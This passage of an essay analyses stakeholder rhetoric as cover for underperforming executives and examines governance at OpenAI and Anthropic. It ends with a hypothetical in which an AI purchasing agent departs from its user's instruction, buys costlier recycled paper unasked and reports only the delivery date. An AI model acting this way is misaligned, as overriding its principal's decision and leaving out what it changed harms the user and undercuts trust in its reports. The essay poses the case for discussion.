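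The coding counts mentions of stakeholders whether or not the executive blames anything on them, and none of the nine examples that Flugum and Souther published does so. Office Depot's remark counted even though the company was presenting its quarter as a success, and Avery Dennison's remark promised long-term value to customers, employees, communities "and, of course, our shareholders". The study therefore measures whether executives mention stakeholders more often after a miss, and reading those mentions as excuses is an inference. The coding also misses some real excuses, since an executive who said that profits fell because she had refused to lay anyone off would not count unless she used the word "stakeholder".

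### Misses and hits

Companies missed the earnings forecast in 29 percent of quarters. The table shows how much a miss raised the chance that executives would use stakeholder language, after allowing for the date, the industry and company characteristics such as size.

| Comparison | Increase after a miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All 24,572 quarterly reports | 2.1 |
| 5,544 reports within one cent of the forecast | 2.0 |
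| Before the Statement | 0.8 |
| After the Statement | 3.9 |
| Smallest third of misses | 2.2 |
| Middle third | 1.8 |
| Largest third | 1.2 (not significant) |

The increase of 2.1 points is large in relative terms, at 38 percent of the 5.55 percent average for all reports. Executives used stakeholder language after about 7 percent of misses and 5 percent of hits. The pattern is clear, but misses explain only about 150 of the roughly 1,360 uses in six years.

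Comparing companies within one cent of the forecast matters because those that just miss it should be much like those that just reach it. Which side a company lands on is less random than the outcome of the narrow shareholder votes that Cheng and colleagues studied, since managers who expect a miss can delay some spending or adjust the accounts. Flugum and Souther checked for unusual accounting adjustments and found no link between them and stakeholder language.

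Missing an earnings forecast raised the odds that executives would use stakeholder language by about 20 percent before the Statement in August 2019, and roughly doubled them afterwards. The general rise in such language does not fully explain the increase. Flugum and Souther suggest that the Statement made the excuse more acceptable and may have alerted managers to its usefulness.

But more than half of the study's post-Statement period fell in the pandemic. Companies that the pandemic hit hard were more likely to miss their forecasts, and their executives also had more reason to talk about employees and customers. A retailer that paid its cashiers extra in April 2020 might have missed its forecast because of those payments, which analysts couldn't have foreseen. The study controls for what happened to all companies in a given quarter, but not for these differences between them, and it reports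 no results that exclude 2020.

### Narrow misses and wide ones

Flugum and Souther found that executives cite stakeholders more readily after a small earnings miss than after a large one. If executives had really sacrificed a lot of profit for stakeholders, the reverse should be true. Their explanation is that a false excuse for a large miss is risky because shareholders will look into it, while nobody bothers to check an excuse for missing by a cent or two.

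The evidence for this difference is weak. The estimate for the largest misses is imprecise and could easily equal the one for the smallest. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the gap shrank to 0.6 points (2.1 against 1.5). A separate test of the misses alone found less stakeholder language as the shortfall grew, but going from a fairly small miss (the 25th percentile) to a fairly large one (the 75th) lowered the chance of such language by about half a percentage point at most.

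If the pattern is real, citing stakeholders can do only so much to protect a manager's job. Boards seldom fire anyone for missing a forecast by one cent a share, and executives with terrible results, who most need protection, seem to cite stakeholders least.

### When executives start and stop

A company that had truly changed its goals would presumably keep talking about them in good quarters. Among companies that used stakeholder language at some point, Flugum and Souther found that missing an earnings forecast made the first use 19 percent more likely. Comparing each company with itself across quarters, they also found that companies that had already used the language were about ten percentage points less likely to use it again when they met or beat the forecast than when they missed it.

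Among chief executives who had never missed a forecast in the job and had never cited stakeholders, a first miss raised the odds of citing them by about 44 percent. For executives with a clean record over the previous five or three years, the increase was about 35 percent and not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

Managers often know before the public does that they have missed a forecast. Executives made few public remarks between the end of a quarter and its earnings announcement, but in those remarks they mentioned stakeholders about 2 points more often when a miss was coming. This evidence is weaker, because the result was not significant when the researchers compared each company with itself at other times.

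These timing tests are the best evidence that executives cite stakeholders opportunistically. They fit poorly with the idea that some companies care about stakeholders, say so consistently and happen to earn less. They fit somewhat better with a milder charge, that executives with good news talk about it and those without any fill the time with statements of purpose. Those executives are still changing the subject, but they may not be trying to avoid judgment.

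### Excuse or earlier decision?

To separate excuses from real decisions to favor stakeholders, Flugum and Souther looked at three signs of such a decision, which were a high ESG score, executive pay spread over a longer period, and pay tied to environmental or social targets. Each was associated with more stakeholder language in general, but the link was weaker after a missed earnings forecast. They conclude that executives at underperforming companies cite stakeholders whether or not they have done anything for stakeholders.

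They call these measures "noisy and imperfect", but their conclusion is still too strong because it treats a weaker link as no link. In a supplementary test restricted to 6,961 earnings misses, companies with higher ESG scores were clearly more likely to use stakeholder language. The odds were about 50 percent higher at the 75th percentile of scores than at the 25th, which is at least as strong a link as in the full sample. This doesn't prove that the talk was sincere either, since a high score may itself reflect good publicity, as the ratings of the Statement's signatories showed.

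The researchers also looked for signs that an executive needed an excuse. They reasoned that a chief executive's job is safer when more of her directors joined the board after she took office, a measure called co-option. Executives with fewer such directors used stakeholder language more, and the difference was larger after a missed forecast. This would fit Cespa and Cestone's prediction that managers look for allies when their jobs are insecure.

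The study's estimates of the effect of co-option are inconsistent. One of the main regressions implies that a fully co-opted board would lower the chance of stakeholder language by 26 percentage points, which is implausible because the average chance is under 6 percent. The effect is less than 1 point and not significant in nearly identical regressions elsewhere in the study, and it is also not significant when the sample is limited to missed forecasts. Whether the executive also chaired the board, the other sign of power, made no clear difference in any version.

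Two further findings count against the idea that generosity to stakeholders caused the misses. Companies that missed forecasts more often had lower ESG scores the next year, and overhead costs were slightly lower in quarters when companies missed. But an annual score and a broad category of spending would not reveal a single quarter of high spending on stakeholders.

### Who kept their jobs

Flugum and Souther's most important test for entrenchment used 5,667 yearly observations of chief executives. They counted the quarters in each year when a company's executives used stakeholder language, then checked whether the chief executive was dismissed the following year. They treated a departure as a dismissal only if the chief executive was under 60.

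Boards are normally more likely to fire a chief executive after poor share returns, but citing stakeholders weakened that link. A company whose shares trailed the market by 20 percentage points over a year would fall near the bottom 25 percent of the sample. By the study's estimates, its chief executive's odds of dismissal were about 28 percent lower if its executives had cited stakeholders in one of that year's four quarters than if they had never done so.

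This is what we would expect if executives used stakeholder talk to protect their jobs, but the estimate is very rough. Taken literally, it means that talking about stakeholders in a single quarter makes share returns almost irrelevant to whether an executive is fired, and that doing so in all four quarters makes an executive more likely to be fired after a good year than after a bad one. The protective effect was not statistically significant when the researchers measured performance by profits relative to assets instead of share returns.

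There were probably too few dismissals to support a stronger conclusion. The test covers dismissals through 2020 and matches them with language from the year before, so it leaves out everything executives said in 2020, when the language was most common. Flugum and Souther don't report how many of the dismissed executives had used it. If 200 chief executives had cited stakeholders in 2019 and boards fire about 4 percent of chief executives a year, only eight of them would have lost their jobs in 2020. Two or three more firings could change the result. Boards might also have kept mediocre chief executives that year to avoid a search during the pandemic.

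Investors seem to have ignored the stakeholder language. Over periods from a few days to more than a month after a missed forecast, share prices fell by about the same amount whether or not executives mentioned stakeholders. Executives who used the language also earned no more than those who didn't.

Directors know more about the company than investors do, so it is odd that they would accept an excuse investors disregard. Flugum and Souther say they have no obvious explanation, but point out that directors also care about their careers and reputations, and that those who sit on several boards may be too busy to investigate. In separate comparisons, the protective effect was significant only at companies with busy boards and only at companies with less co-opted boards. But the estimates for the two levels of co-option are almost the same, 0.92 and 0.80, so the second comparison provides very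 little evidence about which boards accept the excuse.

### Did the language save them?

Flugum and Souther show that executives cite stakeholders more often after missing a quarterly forecast, especially when they miss narrowly. They also show that executives who cited stakeholders at any time in a year were less likely to be dismissed after poor annual share returns. But they never check whether the executives who cited stakeholders to excuse a missed forecast were the ones who kept their jobs. Most of the citations came after the company had met its forecast, so the protected executives may largely have been people who also cited stakeholders after good quarters.

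Other explanations are possible. A board that has told its chief executive to improve safety or keep customers will put less weight on one bad year for the shares, and its executives will talk more about stakeholders. This would produce the same pattern without anyone being fooled. Whether it is good governance depends on whether safety improved, which the study doesn't measure. Job security could also come before the talk about stakeholders, since an executive who knows that her directors support her is freer to talk about something other than earnings.

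In *Is Stakeholder Value an Excuse for Underperforming Managers?*, a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the two researchers warned that proposed laws on stakeholder governance could increase entrenchment. They mentioned Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 bill, which would have required directors of large companies to consider all stakeholders and let employees elect at least 40 percent of the board. Their evidence is much more relevant to the first requirement than to the second. An executive can tell analysts that she serves employees without proving it, but employees with votes could disagree and help to remove her.

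### What other studies of dismissal found

Earlier research used social ratings rather than language, and its first findings suggested the opposite. In *Higher Highs and Lower Lows*, Hubbard, Christensen and Graffin (2017) studied 98 dismissals at Fortune 500 companies between 2003 and 2008. Where shares had done much worse than the industry, chief executives with low social ratings had a 4.2 percent chance of being dismissed, compared with 7.6 percent for those with high ratings. Where shares had done well, a high rating cut the risk by about half. Boards seem to have welcomed social spending when an executive was successful but considered it a distraction when she was failing.

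Shin, Lee and Bansal (2022), in *From a shareholder to stakeholder orientation*, found that boards later changed their minds. They followed 217 large American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015 and measured how much poor profits raised the rate at which boards dismissed chief executives:

| Type of company | 1992–2001 | 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Average social rating | 70% | 103% |
| High social rating | 172% | 45% |
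| Workforce growing fast | 197% | 8% |
| Workforce shrinking fast | 15% | 102% |

Among chief executives with bad results, those who had cut jobs were less likely to be dismissed in the 1990s than those who had not, but more likely in the later period. Shin and colleagues think that directors often can't tell why a company is doing badly, so directors give the benefit of the doubt to executives who do what respectable companies are doing at the time. The sample has only 212 dismissals over 36 years, so the percentages are imprecise, but the reversal appears for both social ratings and layoffs.

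This supports Flugum and Souther in one respect, because it suggests that by the 2010s a reputation for social responsibility protected some executives with poor results. Shao, Sun and Ma (2025), in *ESG Performance and CEO Dismissal*, report the same for listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021, though the protection was weaker in state-owned companies and those with concentrated ownership. They found that a good ESG record also attracted analysts and made financing easier, so boards may have been rewarding something useful. It also takes an executive longer to acquire a rating than to adopt a phrase. If managers gain protection by following the fashion, shareholder language should have protected them just as well when shareholder primacy was in fashion, and Taekjin Shin and Jihae You's study of annual letters suggests it did.

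Boards sometimes also hold executives to account on stakeholders' behalf. In *ESG and CEO turnover around the world*, Colak, Korkeamäki and Meyer found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after environmental or social scandals that drew extreme media coverage, even when the share price had not fallen. This is evidence against the idea that stakeholders' interests serve only to excuse managers, although the scandal has to be very public.

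Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajšek (2024), in *CEO turnover risk and firm environmental performance*, found that a higher risk of CEO dismissal went with lower environmental rankings, and that tying pay to ESG targets barely offset this. Together with the rise in stakeholder talk after missed forecasts, this suggests that a manager under pressure may cut environmental spending but keep talking about stakeholders, which costs less than the concessions Cespa and Cestone describe.

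In *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2023) studied letters to shareholders written between 1955 and 2020. They concluded that companies do seem to announce goals opportunistically, to deflect attention and relieve pressure on management. But they also found that companies announcing environmental and social goals tended to set up programs to pursue them, with unclear results, so an executive who times an announcement opportunistically may still follow through on it.

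Stakeholder language was unusually well received from 2015 to 2020 but has since become less popular. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Talk on S&P 500 Earnings Calls Drops by Three-Quarters* (2025) reported that companies were discussing the environment 76 percent less on earnings calls than three years earlier. Environmental terms are not the same as "stakeholder value", but their decline creates a useful test. If executives cited stakeholders because investors and the public accepted the excuse, those who miss forecasts now should have switched to a different one, whereas some should still cite stakeholders if they meant it.

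## OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that claim discretion for the public good

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each written a duty to the public into their legal structure. This gives them less room than executives at ordinary companies have to drop the word "stakeholder" when it goes out of fashion. Both companies say they exist to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turn out well for humanity, and both have weakened their shareholders' power so that investors can't order them to put profit first.

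The Business Roundtable's critics complained that chief executives were escaping accountability to shareholders. An AI developer's founders can reply that this is intentional, since a leader who has to please shareholders might release a dangerous model to meet a sales target. But someone still has to be able to tell the leaders when they are failing at the mission, and replace them if necessary. That person would have to judge them by "the benefit of humanity", which is an even vaguer standard than the interests of the Roundtable's five stakeholder groups.

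Four questions help show whether the leaders have accepted a real constraint. Is the commitment in binding documents? Has the company changed its conduct because of the commitment, and given something up by doing so? Who can remove the leaders, and on what grounds? Does the company offer its pledge in place of outside rules, or does it invite those rules?

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

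OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money from investors, it kept that business under the nonprofit's board, whose directors had a duty to the mission. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

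OpenAI's employees did most to reverse the dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were hoping to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. But their letter also accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, and complained that directors had told executives that letting the company collapse would be consistent with that mission.

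The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. It concluded that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, and that his conduct had not made his removal necessary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, says Altman had withheld information from the board for years.

OpenAI's staff acted much like Pagano and Volpin's "white squires", except that they defended their manager against a board whose job was to protect the public. Altman didn't need a special appeal to stakeholders to survive, because the staff and investors supported him, and without them the board would have had little left to govern.

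Roberto Tallarita, who wrote the main studies of the Business Roundtable's Statement with Lucian Bebchuk, drew five lessons and one "dire warning" from the turmoil at OpenAI. His *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) argued that good corporate governance can help for a while, but that only governments can deal with catastrophic risks. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reported his warning that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". In his work on the Statement, Tallarita had worried that companies' promises would weaken the demand for regulation, and OpenAI gave him a reason to think that even a promise backed by real legal power was not enough.

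One failed dismissal doesn't prove that such boards can never work. OpenAI's directors gave almost no public reasons and had no replacement ready whom the staff would accept, so a better-prepared board might have succeeded.

### Charters, trusts and policies

Tallarita discussed Anthropic's stock market filing in November 2026 on *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication *Lawfare*. He and the host considered what would keep a safety commitment in force when it conflicts sharply with profit. That depends partly on how easily the company can change the commitment.

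Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the legal form that shareholders had asked several of the Statement's signatories to adopt. Its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". But under Delaware law, directors of such a company owe no duty to the people its purpose is meant to help, much as Georgia's constituency statute gives factory workers no enforceable claim. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance that purpose against profit.

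Anthropic's founders added a second layer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with the power to elect most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by lawyers who helped design it, explains that it is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose instead of particular people. It therefore has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting them. The company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust.

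Under the 2023 design, the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. A supermajority of shareholders can also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" that protects shareholders against the trustees. It is a sensible precaution in case trustees act rashly, but it also means that a large enough group of investors could loosen the company's commitment to its mission if the mission became expensive enough.

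OpenAI had planned to free its business from its nonprofit's control, but gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 percent.

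Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, published her conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop a model's release. The Foundation appoints the business's directors and can remove them, and Delaware gets advance notice of major governance changes.

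On paper, this duty is stricter than Anthropic's because the directors have only one thing to serve, at least on safety, which removes the balancing that Jensen objected to. A public official who doesn't own shares in the company or work there also backs the duty.

The weak point is the supervision, because almost the same people, including Altman, initially sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the business. Jennings required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, to stay off the business's board, but gave OpenAI a year to comply. The restructuring also abolished OpenAI's promise, in place since 2019, to cap investors' returns and give everything above the cap to the nonprofit. That promise was also in a binding document, but OpenAI dropped it when it wanted a structure that investors liked better.

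Policies are easier to change than charters, and both companies have changed theirs. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

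Kaplan's argument is serious, because a company that stops while three others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But the argument was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. This is a problem for Mayer's case for publishing a purpose in advance, because in this case the people the purpose was supposed to constrain later replaced it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers something weaker in its place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but the test is what he and his colleagues believe, so no outsider can ever show that Anthropic should have stopped and did not.

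### What the commitments have cost

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that outsiders could have checked. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team doing this work broke up in May 2024. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

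Anthropic's best recent evidence that it uses its discretion for the public good is its decision to delay pretraining its next model. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off this first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it. He adds that no incident had prompted the decision, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

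Anthropic also promised to wait at least 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Forecasters tried to estimate how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training | 2 to 3 days (median) |
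| A 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days |
| A 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days |

The first estimate concerns the arrival of dangerous capabilities. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and appears in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The other two estimates, which concern the arrival of superintelligence, come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. That paper uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate.

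The six-week training delay matters much less than the 14-day wait, presumably because it happens only once and smaller experiments continue during it. The wait presumably also matters more because it recurs with every new model, at a stage when AI is doing most of the research. Even so, its effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. These estimates depend on many guesses about the future, so the exact number of days means little.

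They do show that a company can sacrifice a lot without achieving much for the public. If Anthropic leads its nearest competitor by three months, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. The delay is then a fairly costly signal of the kind Dammann and Lawrence looked for in the Statement, and evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. But it gives everyone else less than an extra week. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two in his first essay on the subject, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide it.

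Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading afterward, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is poor evidence, as the studies of the Statement showed, and investors may have liked a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors. But shareholders who thought they were losing something valuable would normally have sold.

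The critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

### When safety and success point the same way

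On November 18, 2026, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published a statement against Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), they object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its pause commitments. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers agree on little else, and include safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

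Anthropic's own documents support part of this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, reports that the core of Anthropic's business plan is using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone in any serious way. The training delay a month later is a modest exception.

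Amodei calls his answer a "Race to the Top". He argues that a successful company that behaves responsibly attracts the best staff and pressures its competitors to copy it. He denies that the phrase means building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

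Even if this is all true, it leaves the leaders with a very forgiving standard. They can say that growing quickly serves Anthropic's mission because a leading company has more influence, and that slowing down serves it because caution is good. A manager who can count both as success has the same advantage as the chief executive who picks her measure of success after seeing the results, even if the manager isn't cynical.

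The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a version of this charge in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). He argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. On this view, sincerity is part of the problem, because someone who knows she is making excuses may at least feel embarrassed about them.

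### Who can remove the leaders

The OpenAI Foundation can replace the business's directors, who can dismiss Altman, and the attorney general's conditions don't require them to prove misconduct first. The old board also had the power to dismiss him in 2023, but his dismissal didn't last because the staff and Microsoft could leave, which no charter can prevent.

Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the classes of stock in its October 2026 filing, of which these matter most:

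| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | At most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares exist |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including directors the trust doesn't choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of most of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

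Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. It defends the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Two months earlier, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the plan who said it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

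The founders' share entrenches them. The mission may justify this, but there are other possible explanations, since many founders get extra votes without claiming to protect humanity. Nearly half of the American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Shareholders don't necessarily suffer under these arrangements. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, found that technology companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with equal voting rights trailed slightly.

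Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and can do so without losing the controlling vote. Each owns about 240 million of roughly 17 billion shares. If they rejected a product that would have added $10 billion to the company's value, the decision would cost each of them about $140 million today, but about $28 million after the gift.

Giving away their shares removes the founders' motive to betray the mission for profit, so they have less reason to sell a dangerous product. That is excellent, but the gift also removes the ordinary financial reason to run the company well, because the founders lose less money from pet projects, favors to friends, and every other departure from profit. Cheng and colleagues studied the same problem in corporate giving.

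The trust is supposed to supply the missing discipline. It elects four of the seven directors, who could dismiss the chief executive if all four agreed. Its current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. All of them have reputations to protect. Morley and colleagues had described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety.

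The trust also lacks full control over one of its four board seats, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. When the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The founders' share elects the other three directors, so if the employees side with the founders, together they can keep a majority of four out of seven.

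Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, also sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic lists its shares, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to give her the seat. The trust's control therefore lets a founder help decide whether to follow the trust's wishes.

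An employee vote may still be a good idea. Anthropic's staff know the company well, and many joined because of its mission. They might stop trustees who had lost touch with the technology or come under political pressure. But they also own shares and work for the founders, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive almost unanimously. Letting employees settle a dispute between the founders and the trust is therefore likely to favor the founders.

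One of the four directors the trust had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in late October. That left six directors, only half of them chosen by the trust. In early October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. The trust could have regained its majority at any point by filling the seat. In the same post, loops complained that the trust's governing agreement was not public, so outsiders couldn't check what else might limit the trust's powers.

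Some provisions limit the founders' power. If most of them can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's, and it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. But Anthropic will then switch to a staggered board, a takeover defense that most large American companies have given up. Anthropic's leaders could say that they want to stop an authoritarian government or a reckless billionaire from buying control of a dangerous technology, which is a better reason than most companies had, but the defense would protect a mediocre manager just as well.

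### Asking for rules

Cespa and Cestone's theory implies that if Anthropic's leaders were using the mission to make themselves indispensable, they would resist laws that would also bind their successors. The filing that Mowshowitz read presents the founders as special, but Amodei has been asking for such laws.

His November essay proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower progress at the frontier. He wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A company can consistently accept a longer wait when its competitors must wait too, though a critic could call the difference hypocrisy.

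A company can ask for regulation and still end up with less of it, depending on the details of the bill. In October 2026, a draft federal law written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law.

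OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favor strict state AI laws.

On November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. According to The Next Web, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

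Including a number gives this promise an advantage over most in the history of stakeholder governance. But it requires nothing of OpenAI until its competitors agree, and the number may be a poor measure. Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He published the company's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward kinds of training that it doesn't capture. OpenAI would also help choose the measure by which others judge it, as executives do when they set their own bonus targets.

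In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. They say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its pause.

Legal scholars doubt that company promises can replace regulation. Strine (2025), an article by a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that outside regulation is still essential and warns against letting corporations undermine it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, criticizes the document that sets out how Claude should behave, arguing that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions the public should still be debating. Tallarita has the same worry about the Statement, although Anthropic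 does ask for laws.

So far the evidence is against the simplest version of that charge. Both companies publicly say that voluntary action is not enough, which the Business Roundtable never said about its Statement. But asking for a law commits them to little unless one passes. A better test will be how they respond when legislators propose a law stricter than they would like.

### Auditors, and the people who know

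Trustees, foundations and attorneys general can't enforce a mission if they don't know what goes on inside the company. Employees know, but they depend on the managers they would have to report.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or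 speaking out".

An outsider can't tell who is right. Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information, and working on safety doesn't excuse an employee who breaks a reasonable rule. But a company that wanted to silence a critic could cite the same rule. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff acted together, they brought back a chief executive in five days, but three employees who acted on their own lost their jobs.

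Outside inspectors are one way around this. Anthropic says it has begun working with evaluators who have access much like an employee's. In December 2026 the White House announced dates for a wider set of commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
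|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they could not check the Statement's promise to deal fairly with suppliers in the same way. Still, the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also choose their own auditors. Financial auditing had a similar weakness until Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor and created a board to inspect auditors.

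Even a good auditor can only give evidence to people who have the power to remove executives, but that evidence may still be valuable. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they asked 770 people to take their reasons on trust. A critical report from an outsider might have persuaded some of them to wait before signing the letter. Anthropic's trustees would need a similar report if they ever confronted seven founders whose employees can vote on the result.

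## AI agents that put a public interest ahead of their user's instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic claim discretion to act for the public, and they must also decide how much of that discretion to give their models. Models increasingly work as AI agents, software that books travel, pays bills or orders supplies with little supervision. Such an agent might depart from its user's instructions because it judges that doing so would benefit other people.

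Suppose an office manager tells an AI purchasing agent to order 1,000 boxes of printer paper from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday. The cheapest paper costs $40 a box. Without asking, the agent orders recycled paper from a cleaner mill for $46 a box and reports that the paper will arrive on Friday. The company has spent an extra $6,000 on an environmental benefit that nobody there chose.

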